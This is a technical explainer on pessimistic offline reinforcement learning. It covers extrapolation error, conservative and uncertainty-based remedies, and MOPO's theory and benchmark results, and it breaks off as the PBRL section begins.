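# Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: how MOPO, PBRL and RORL handle unfamiliar data, and why that does not guarantee safety at every step

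## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why are actions missing from the data a problem?

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying out actions itself. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result, adjusts its behaviour and acts again. This trial and error is practical in a video game but dangerous in a hospital. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the subject, gives medical treatment as an example. Records of what physicians did and how their patients fared already exist, but letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable.

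The records contain only the outcomes of actions that someone took. To do better than those records, an algorithm must estimate the outcomes of actions nobody took, and these estimates can be badly wrong. The standard learning procedure makes this worse because it favors estimates that are too high. MOPO (2020), PBRL (2022) and RORL (2022) respond with pessimism, lowering an estimated reward or value where the estimate is uncertain.

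### States, actions and values

At each time step the learner, or agent, finds itself in a *state* $s$, such as the position and joint speeds of a robot. It takes an *action* $a$, receives a numerical *reward* $r$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability to each possible action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*,

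$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29.

Most of the methods below work through a *Q-function*. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With an accurate Q-function for the best policy, acting well is easy: in every state, take the action with the highest value. That Q-function also satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

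$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from arbitrary values, picks a recorded step, computes the right-hand side (the *target*), moves the left-hand side towards it, and repeats. Each estimate is therefore updated using other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. When actions are continuous, as with motor torques, searching for the maximum is impractical, so *actor-critic* methods approximate it by training a second network, the policy, to output actions with high Q-values.

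### The dataset and the behaviour policy

In the offline setting, the algorithm receives only a file of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the file is called the *behaviour policy*, and the file often comes with no description of it. It may have been a random controller, a partly trained program, a human operator or an expert. Only some datasets consist of *demonstrations*, meaning behaviour recorded as an example to follow.

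The simplest approach when the demonstrations are good is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives the basic objective as the squared distance $(\pi(s) - a)^2$ between the policy's action and the recorded action, averaged over the data. This objective doesn't use rewards, so cloning can do poorly on a dataset that mixes skilled and useless behaviour.

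Cloning has a second weakness, even when every recorded action is optimal. One mistake can carry the agent to a state unlike any in the data, where it may go on making mistakes until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues restate the known result that if the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on its mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If experts could also label the states the clone visits, the guarantee would grow only with $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

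Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle improve on the behaviour it learns from. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls one way of doing this *stitching*. If some recorded trajectories run from A to B and others from B to C, an algorithm can combine them into a route from A to C that does not appear in the data.

### How the maximum selects the errors

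Suppose an agent is in a corridor with three positions. In every record, it moves forward from position 1 to 2 to 3 and earns a reward of 1 for leaving position 3, which ends the episode. At position 3 the agent could also "jump", which earns nothing, but no record includes that action. A neural network still outputs a number for it. Suppose that number is 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Position and recorded action | True value | Learned value |
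|---|---|---|
| 3, forward | 1 | 1 |
| 2, forward | 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| 1, forward | 0.81 | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 |

The value of moving forward from position 3 is correct, but the values at positions 1 and 2 are wrong even though the data cover those steps completely. This is because the target for position 2 uses the maximum value over all actions at position 3, which is the false 5. The final policy jumps at position 3 and earns nothing.

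An online agent would jump once, receive no reward, and correct its estimate. The offline dataset contains no jumps, so nothing corrects the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. They proved that when the Q-function is a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a fictitious environment. In that environment, every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial Q-value.

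This can happen even if the errors are not biased upwards. Suppose ten unseen actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest estimate will be +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

With neural networks, the error can also grow from one update to the next, because raising the output for one action tends to raise it for similar actions. Suppose a recorded action always returns the agent to the same state with a reward of 1. Its true value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 10. If the network's output for some unseen action is always 20 per cent higher than for the recorded one, each update replaces the recorded action's value $Q$ with $1 + 0.9 \times 1.2\,Q$. Starting from the correct value of 10, the estimate rises to 11.8, 13.7 and 15.8, and passes 1,000 at the fiftieth update.

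*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error in a Q-value after an update is at most the new fitting error plus $\gamma$ times the previous update's largest expected error at the next state. Training reduces the fitting error only on state-action pairs in the dataset.

Experiments support this. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic algorithm offline on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other did far worse in every trial. Even when trained on expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues ran a different algorithm, soft actor-critic,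 on expert data from a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The agent's returns were negative although its Q-values were enormous. Adding more data of the same kind did not fix this, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting, since more data usually reduces it.

During this kind of training, the algorithm evaluates unfamiliar *actions*, but only in states that appear in the records. Unfamiliar *states* arise after deployment, when the policy moves away from the data.

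### Three families of remedy

*Policy constraints* keep the learned policy near the behaviour policy, so that the Bellman target rarely calls on a strange action. The plainest example is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding a cloning term to an online algorithm named TD3. The policy maximises the average over the data of

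$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

so it seeks high value and pays for its distance from the recorded action $a$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Apart from rescaling the states, this was the only change, and it matched the best offline algorithms of the time.

BEAR, introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2019, applies a looser constraint. It aims to keep the policy within the *support* of the data, meaning the actions that the behaviour policy takes with more than some small probability, but lets it choose freely among them. This matters most when the behaviour policy is close to random. A policy that had to match the recorded frequencies would then also act almost at random, while one that only had to stay within the support could always take the best action. BEAR approximates the support constraint using a distance computed between samples of the recorded actions and samples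 of the policy's own actions. Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound showing that permitting a wider set of policies lets in more extrapolation error, while a narrower set may exclude good policies.

*Uniform penalties* leave the policy alone and lower the Q-values of unseen actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known case, CQL, which adds this term to the usual training loss:

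$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]\big)$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the actions that the current policy favours and $\beta$ for the recorded ones. Minimising the loss lowers the values of the favoured actions and raises the values of the recorded ones. These effects cancel where the two coincide. With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, although individual Q-values may still be too high.

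*Uncertainty penalties* reduce an estimate more when the data leave it more uncertain. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PBRL, criticises CQL for penalising all out-of-distribution actions alike, which can make it needlessly conservative. The paper argues that an action only slightly different from recorded ones should receive a small penalty, because nearby data provide a good deal of information about it. MOPO, PBRL and RORL all use uncertainty penalties. MOPO penalises rewards according to the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment, PBRL penalises values according to the disagreement among several Q-functions, and RORL extends such a value penalty to slightly perturbed observations.

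### Two kinds of uncertainty

When the goal is to choose the action with the best average reward, a penalty of this sort should depend only on *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin. After ten thousand trials, the observed average will be very close to 1, but the next reward will be as unpredictable as ever.

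An *ensemble* offers a practical way to measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data. The designer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and computes the standard deviation of their outputs. Where data are plentiful, the networks all learn the same averages, so their outputs agree even if individual outcomes are noisy. In the coin example, all of them would settle near 1. Far from the data, the outputs are unconstrained and vary with each network's starting weights. When samples are few, aleatoric noise also raises the standard deviation somewhat, because a noisy average takes more data to estimate accurately.

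Bai and colleagues illustrate this with ten networks of identical design, fitted to 60 points in a plane. The spread among their outputs is low around the points and rises smoothly with distance from them. This two-dimensional toy problem shows the mechanism clearly, but it is weak evidence that the same holds for a robot with dozens of sensors and joints.

### Why choose the best worst case?

The basic argument for pessimism can be made without neural networks. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) make it with a bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions, or *arms*, each of which gives a random reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the dataset has very different numbers of samples from three arms. The intervals below follow from Hoeffding's inequality, and all three hold at once with at least 95 per cent probability.

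| Arm | Samples | True mean | Estimated mean | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| C | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Arm C paid out four times in five tries, which happens by luck about 8 per cent of the time. If we choose the arm with the highest estimate, we get C and lose 0.30 against the best arm, A. Choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound gives B instead, which reduces the loss to 0.10.

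The pessimistic rule misses the best arm here, but its loss has a limit. Write $R(a)$ for an arm's true mean, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, $a^*$ for the best arm and $\hat a$ for the chosen one. As long as the bounds are valid,

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The left inequality holds because the chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound, and the right one holds because the chosen arm has the highest lower bound. The loss therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best arm's true mean, here 0.17, however poorly the data cover arm C.

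A rule that relies on plain estimates needs enough data on every arm, or in longer problems on every policy it might select, a condition called *all-policy coverage*. A decision tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has over a million paths, too many for any dataset of reasonable size to cover. A pessimistic rule needs only *single-policy coverage*, which means the data must cover the states and actions that one good policy would visit. Jiang and Xie show that the guarantee carries over to problems of many steps, under technical assumptions about the class of functions used to represent values. The comparison policy need not be optimal, so if the data miss the optimum, a pessimistic algorithm can still perform nearly as well as the best policy they do cover. Pessimism cannot make up for data that cover no good policy. The guarantee also applies only to expected return, so it does not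 ensure that the policy avoids a forbidden state at every step.

### The D4RL benchmark

To compare such methods, researchers commonly use D4RL, the collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator that serves only to test the finished policy. The most familiar tasks ask a simulated robot (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker2d) to run, hop or walk. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists five types of dataset for them:

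| Type | Where the data come from |
|---|---|
| Random | A policy that acts at random |
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early |
| Medium-replay | Everything recorded while training the medium policy |
| Medium-expert | Suboptimal and expert data combined |
| Expert | An expert policy |

Other tasks use mazes that require stitching together parts of different trajectories, or a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. One type of dataset for the hand has only 25 human demonstrations per task.

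Results appear as a *normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, though a method can score below 0 or above 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this measure. It gives the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert, so an average return of 6,000 scores about 50.6. The reference returns are the same across dataset types, so a score of 50 means the same level of performance whether the algorithm learned from a random policy's data or an expert's.

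Because the score is an average, it can hide bad episodes. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average for several trained policies. Policies trained online showed little difference. All the offline algorithms they tested, including their own, produced policies that sometimes did far worse than their average. The two researchers therefore questioned using such methods where safety is critical.

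## How does MOPO penalise the errors of a learned model?

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) first uses the dataset to train a model of the environment, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. It then trains a policy using this model as a simulator, and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions look unreliable.

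In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) wanted a policy that could go beyond the recorded data, because the recorded behaviour may be poor and the new task may differ from the one the recorded agent was performing. They chose to learn a model of the environment because every transition helps train it, even when rewards are rare, and because supervised learning avoids the bootstrapping that lets errors in Q-values grow.

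The policy may exploit errors in the learned model. For example, a simulated robot might find a twist of the leg that the model predicts will throw it forward at great speed, but that would actually make it fall over. Offline training collects no new data that could correct the model's error.

### From errors in the model to errors in the return

Let $T$ be the real dynamics, which give the probability of each next state, and let $\hat T$ be the learned version. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its expected discounted return in the model. For now, we assume that the reward function is known, so the model differs from the real environment only in its transitions.

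Yu and colleagues relate the two returns with a *telescoping lemma*, which they adapted from earlier work. Imagine running the policy in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment after that, and let $W_j$ be the expected return. Then $W_0$ is the real return and $W_\infty$ is the model's, so

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j)$$

The two returns in each bracket differ in a single transition, the one from step $j$ to step $j+1$, which comes from the model in one case and from the environment in the other. The effect of that transition is

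$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}[V(s')]$$

where $V(s')$ is the expected real return from $s'$ onwards under the same policy. Adding up the discounted effects gives the lemma:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}[G(s_t,a_t)]$$

Suppose the model is perfect except at the third step, where it puts the robot in a state worth 10 but the real environment would put it in a state worth 7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model overestimates the return by $0.9^3 \times 3$, or about 2.19.

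The states $s_t$ in this sum are the ones the policy visits in the model, so an offline algorithm can generate as many of them as it needs. It cannot compute $G$, however, because $G$ depends on $V$, the policy's real value, which is unknown. MOPO therefore replaces $G$ with an upper bound that depends only on how far the model's prediction is from the truth.

### Bounding the effect of one wrong prediction

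If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It follows that

$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big)$$

In the worst case, the model shifts that much probability from a state with zero value to the most valuable state. Yu and colleagues state the bound for rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, but with this definition of distance, the bound needs an extra factor of two for that range.

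In a deterministic environment, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, whether a prediction is wrong by a millimetre or a metre. The paper offers an alternative for environments where nearby states have similar values. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the *Wasserstein distance*, which in the deterministic case is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. However, $L$ is usually impossible to verify, so Yu and colleagues prefer total variation unless they know something about the environment in advance.

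### The penalised reward

Now suppose we have a function $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than the distance between $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$. Yu and colleagues call it an *admissible error estimator*. MOPO replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ be the return in the model with this reward. The penalty at each step is at least as large as the most that the model's error at that step could have added to the return. Therefore

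$$\tilde\eta(\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[u(s_t,a_t)] \;\le\; \eta(\pi)$$

This holds for every policy, so a policy that scores well in the penalised model must do at least that well in reality.

With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99. A model error of 0.01 then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward. An error of 0.02 makes the penalised reward negative even when the original reward is 1.

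The figure is so large because values can reach 100. A one per cent chance of mistaking a state with value 0 for one with value 100 inflates the estimate by one unit. Most errors are much less serious. If the model gets a knee angle slightly wrong, for example, the predicted state usually has about the same value as the real one. The theoretical $\lambda$ penalises every error as if it were the worst possible, so a policy trained with it could end up avoiding nearly everything the model doesn't predict perfectly.

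In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$. They advise a larger value if $u$ underestimates the true error and a smaller one if $u$ overestimates it. On D4RL they used values from 0.5 to 5, which are not directly comparable with 99 because the $u$ in their program is not a total variation distance.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 4.4, concerns $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest return in the penalised model. Write $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that a policy takes in the model. Then

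$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

In the proof, the real return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy $\pi$. The penalised return of $\pi$ equals its model return minus $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and its model return is at most another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below its real return.

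MOPO's policy achieves at least the return of any other policy minus a penalty for the model's possible errors along that other policy's path. The argument has the same form as the one for choosing the bandit arm with the highest lower confidence bound. If the other policy is the behaviour policy, this suggests that MOPO should do about as well as the recorded behaviour or better, because the model is likely to be accurate near the data. If the other policy is optimal, MOPO comes close to the optimum when the error estimate is small along the optimal path. That path doesn't have to appear in the dataset as long as the model predicts it well, so MOPO can justify leaving the data.

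The theorem assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy in the penalised model and that $u$ never underestimates the model's error. The second assumption is much harder to satisfy, because it must hold even for states and actions for which the dataset contains no evidence.

The guarantee can be uninformative even when its assumptions hold. With the same numbers as before, if $u$ is 0.01 at every step of the optimal path, its discounted sum is 1 and the theorem subtracts $2 \times 99 \times 1 = 198$ from a return that cannot exceed 100. To reduce the subtracted amount to 10, $u$ would have to average about 0.0005. The theorem explains well why one would subtract a penalty of this form, but it is much less useful for predicting how well a trained policy will perform.

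### The algorithm

MOPO is a modification of MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a 2019 algorithm for online learning. On the D4RL tasks it works as follows:

1. Train seven networks on the dataset, each of which outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. Keep the five with the lowest prediction error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Draw a starting state from the dataset. Let the current policy choose an action, pick one of the networks at random, and sample the next state and reward from its distribution. Continue for $h$ steps, where $h$ is 1 or 5.
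3. Subtract $\lambda u$ from each simulated reward and store the result.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Each batch has 256 transitions, 5 per cent of them from the dataset and the rest simulated. Then return to step 2.

The simulated runs, or *rollouts*, are short because errors accumulate when each prediction starts from the previous one. Every rollout begins at a recorded state, so the policy trains only on states that the model reaches within $h$ steps of the data.

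Without the penalty, the procedure is essentially MBPO with no new data coming in. Yu and colleagues found that this did surprisingly well, outscoring plain SAC on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, though neither algorithm was designed for offline use. When they trained MBPO on simulated transitions alone, it did better than the version with 5 per cent real data on six of the 12 datasets, so the real transitions in step 4 seem to contribute little.

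### What the implemented penalty measures

The theory requires an upper bound on the model's error, and nobody can compute one for a neural network. The program uses this instead:

$$u(s,a) = \max_{i}\, \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a) \rVert$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ holds the standard deviations that network $i$ predicts for the components of the next state and the reward, and the norm combines them into a single number. So $u$ is the largest of these numbers in the ensemble. It measures predicted noise in the outcome, not differences between the networks' predictions.

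Suppose five networks each predict a robot's next speed:

| Case | Predicted means | Predicted standard deviations | MOPO's $u$ | Largest distance of a mean from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a noisy outcome | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Confident contradiction | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 each | 0.1 | 2 |

MOPO penalises the first case five times as heavily as the second, although the second is the typical sign of missing data.

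Predicted noise should be somewhat related to model error, because the training loss for a wrong prediction is smaller if the network also predicted a wide spread. The network therefore learns to predict a wide spread wherever it fits the training data badly. Taking the maximum across networks adds some caution, since a single network that predicts a wide spread is enough to raise the penalty. Far from the data, though, nothing trains the predicted spread to be wide. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no theoretical guarantees and justify it by its performance. Theorem 4.4 does not cover the implementation they ran, because nobody has shown that its $u$ is never too low.

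The 2020 MOPO algorithm does not base its penalty on ensemble disagreement, but later texts often get this wrong. Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the uncertainty in "MOPO-style methods" is typically epistemic and that ensemble disagreement provides the estimate. That description fits only some of MOPO's successors. *UNIQ* (2026) attributes a disagreement penalty to MOPO itself.

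*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula correctly and uses it without a fixed $\lambda$. Its method, HiP3, treats predicted return and uncertainty as separate objectives, trains a set of policies that balance them differently, and selects among the policies once online interaction begins. This avoids choosing $\lambda$ in advance, but does not help someone who must deploy a policy without further interaction.

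### A hard threshold instead of a gradual penalty

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) developed another model-based method, MOReL, at the same time as MOPO. MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is guaranteed to be at most a threshold $\alpha$. In a known pair, the agent receives the reward with no deduction. An unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

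As with MOPO, neural networks can't provide the guarantee in the definition, so implementations approximate it. *DT²* (2026), which includes MOReL among its baselines, trains four models and measures uncertainty by how far apart their predictions are. It sets the threshold at the mean of those distances on the training transitions plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

The two methods also have different guarantees. MOPO's depends on the total error along a policy's path, while MOReL's depends on how soon the optimal policy first does something unknown. If that happens at step $T$, the bound on MOReL's loss includes the term

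$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100. The term is about 1.3 if the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 500, but 121, more than half the range of returns, if it does so at step 50.

Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas in MOReL a single unknown action ends the rollout. The advantage of MOReL's threshold is that once a state-action pair is classed as unknown, the policy cannot benefit from anything the model predicts beyond that point. In MOPO, a large enough predicted reward can still outweigh the penalty if $\lambda$ is too small.

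### Results on D4RL in 2020

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the leading methods of the time on 12 D4RL datasets. The comparison included BEAR and BRAC-v, the latter of which penalises value estimates according to the policy's distance from the behaviour policy. The scores are normalised, and those for MOPO and MBPO are averages over six training runs.

| Dataset | Robot | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
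|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 | **35.4** |
| Random | Hopper | 1.6 | 9.5 | **12.0** | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Random | Walker2d | 9.8 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 | **13.6** |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 36.1 | 38.6 | **45.5** | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| Medium | Hopper | 29.0 | **47.6** | 32.3 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 6.6 | 33.2 | **81.3** | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 38.4 | 36.2 | 45.9 | 47.3 | **53.1** |
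| Medium-replay | Hopper | 11.8 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 49.8 | **67.5** |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 11.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 22.2 | **39.0** |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 9.7 | **63.3** |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | **111.9** | 4.0 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 6.4 | 26.0 | **66.6** | 7.6 | 44.6 |

MOPO had the highest score on six datasets, including all three medium-replay datasets. It did worse on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in these datasets vary too little for the model to generalise well. They also write that MOPO was the strongest on most of the medium-expert datasets, but the table supports this for only one of the three.

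On the medium-expert data for Hopper, behaviour cloning scored 111.9 and MOPO 23.7. Half of that dataset comes from a fully trained policy, and copying the data worked far better than learning a model and training a new policy in it. MBPO averaged 56.0 on the same data, so the penalty may have hurt performance here, although MBPO's scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 34.5). MOPO outscored MBPO on the other 11 datasets.

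The scores also benefited from tuning that would rarely be possible in real applications. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 and penalties of 1 and 5, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Someone with only a hospital's records couldn't choose the best combination this way, because they would have no simulator to test each one in.

The MOPO paper includes a medical example, a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs. The data came from the first 200,000 steps of training an online SAC agent. MOPO achieved an average return of 13,485, compared with 11,709 for BEAR and 15,986 for the best recorded episode. SAC trained online reached 25,716, so learning from the recorded data still fell far short of learning by trial.

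### Two tasks that require leaving the data

To test whether MOPO could go beyond its data, Yu and colleagues built two tasks using data from agents trained to do something else. For the first, they trained SAC to make the HalfCheetah robot run forward, recorded all million steps of training, and then recalculated the rewards so that jumping high while running received the highest rewards. For the second, they used data from a four-legged robot called Ant learning to run straight ahead, and changed the reward to favour running at an angle of 30 degrees.

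| Average return | HalfCheetah jump | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded episode | −1,022.6 | 866.7 |
| Best recorded episode | 1,808.6 | 2,311.9 |
| BEAR | 16.8 | 1,658.2 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |
| MBPO | 2,971.4 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | 4,016.6 | 2,530.9 |

In the jumping task, MOPO's average return was more than twice that of the best episode in the data, and neither of the methods that stay near the recorded behaviour came close to that episode. The evidence from Ant is weaker. MOPO beat the best recorded episode by only 9 per cent, and BRAC-v also slightly exceeded it, although the paper states that model-free methods could not. MOPO's average was 198 higher than BRAC-v's, and both had standard deviations of almost 140.

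For these two tasks, Yu and colleagues changed the algorithm to choose rollout actions at random instead of from the policy. This worked better, perhaps because it exposed the policy to more unfamiliar states. They also lengthened the rollouts for Ant to 25 steps.

MOPO generalised less well to sharper turns. At 45 degrees, its average return was 2,571, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees it averaged 841, about the same as the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. The records contained little useful experience of running sideways, and the model could not make up for this.

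### Which parts of MOPO matter?

Yu and colleagues also ran versions of MOPO with different penalties. One used disagreement, measured as the largest distance between a network's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. Another used the model's true prediction error, which requires access to the simulator to calculate. The figures are average returns ± standard deviations.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | HalfCheetah jump | Ant at 30 degrees |
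|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

Removing the penalty did not change the average return on the ordinary HalfCheetah dataset, though it made the runs less consistent. The penalty was decisive on the two tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data. These results fit the theory, since a policy that stays where the model is accurate has few errors to exploit.

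Predicted noise did somewhat better than disagreement on both of the harder tasks, but the gaps are about the size of the standard deviations. Penalising the true prediction error was supposed to give the best result that any estimate could achieve, yet MOPO scored slightly higher on the jumping task, so a more accurate error estimate doesn't always produce a better policy. Replacing the maximum over the ensemble with an average also changed little, with scores of 4,166 against 4,141 on the jumping task over three runs.

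### MOPO on physical robots

MOPO's own experiments were all in simulators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted the method to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their version, MOPO-PPO, keeps the penalised reward but changes most of the rest of the method.

The model receives the last 32 time steps and learns to predict the next eight by feeding its own predictions back in. It has five output heads on top of a shared network, and $u$ is the variance of their five mean predictions, so MOPO-PPO penalises disagreement among the heads. Li and colleagues use PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead of SAC. PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy, and robotics researchers have found it more dependable for walking. The rollouts last 100 steps,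 or two seconds of movement, compared with at most five steps for MOPO on D4RL.

Over rollouts of that length, errors have far more time to build up, so the penalty must grow with them. On ANYmal D, Li and colleagues compared predicted movements with recorded ones and found that disagreement rose with prediction error. They then tested three values of $\lambda$. At 0.2, the policy earned high rewards in the model but did poorly in the real dynamics. At 2.0, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1.0 avoided both problems. In simulated walking tasks, methods with no uncertainty penalty produced policies that collided and fell.

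The mixture of training data also mattered. A policy trained from 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real transitions scored 0.91, compared with 0.82 using simulated data alone. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and a model-free policy trained online in simulation scored 0.88. The real data, about an hour of recordings, were not enough for stable training on their own. They lacked labels for when the robot's feet and knees touched something, which the model needs to calculate rewards accurately. They also came from a competent policy that never fell, so they contained no examples of falls.

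## How does PBRL use disagreement among value estimates?

PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping for offline RL) trains ten Q-functions on the same dataset and lowers an action's value where their estimates disagree. It does not use a model of the environment because Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid the added complexity of learning one, and a learned model may also fail when the environment is noisy or has many dimensions. But without a model, PBRL has to learn its values and their uncertainty at the same time, and each depends on the other. MOPO does not have this problem because it finishes its model before it trains a policy, so its uncertainty estimate stays fixed during policy training.

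### Bootstrapped Q-functions

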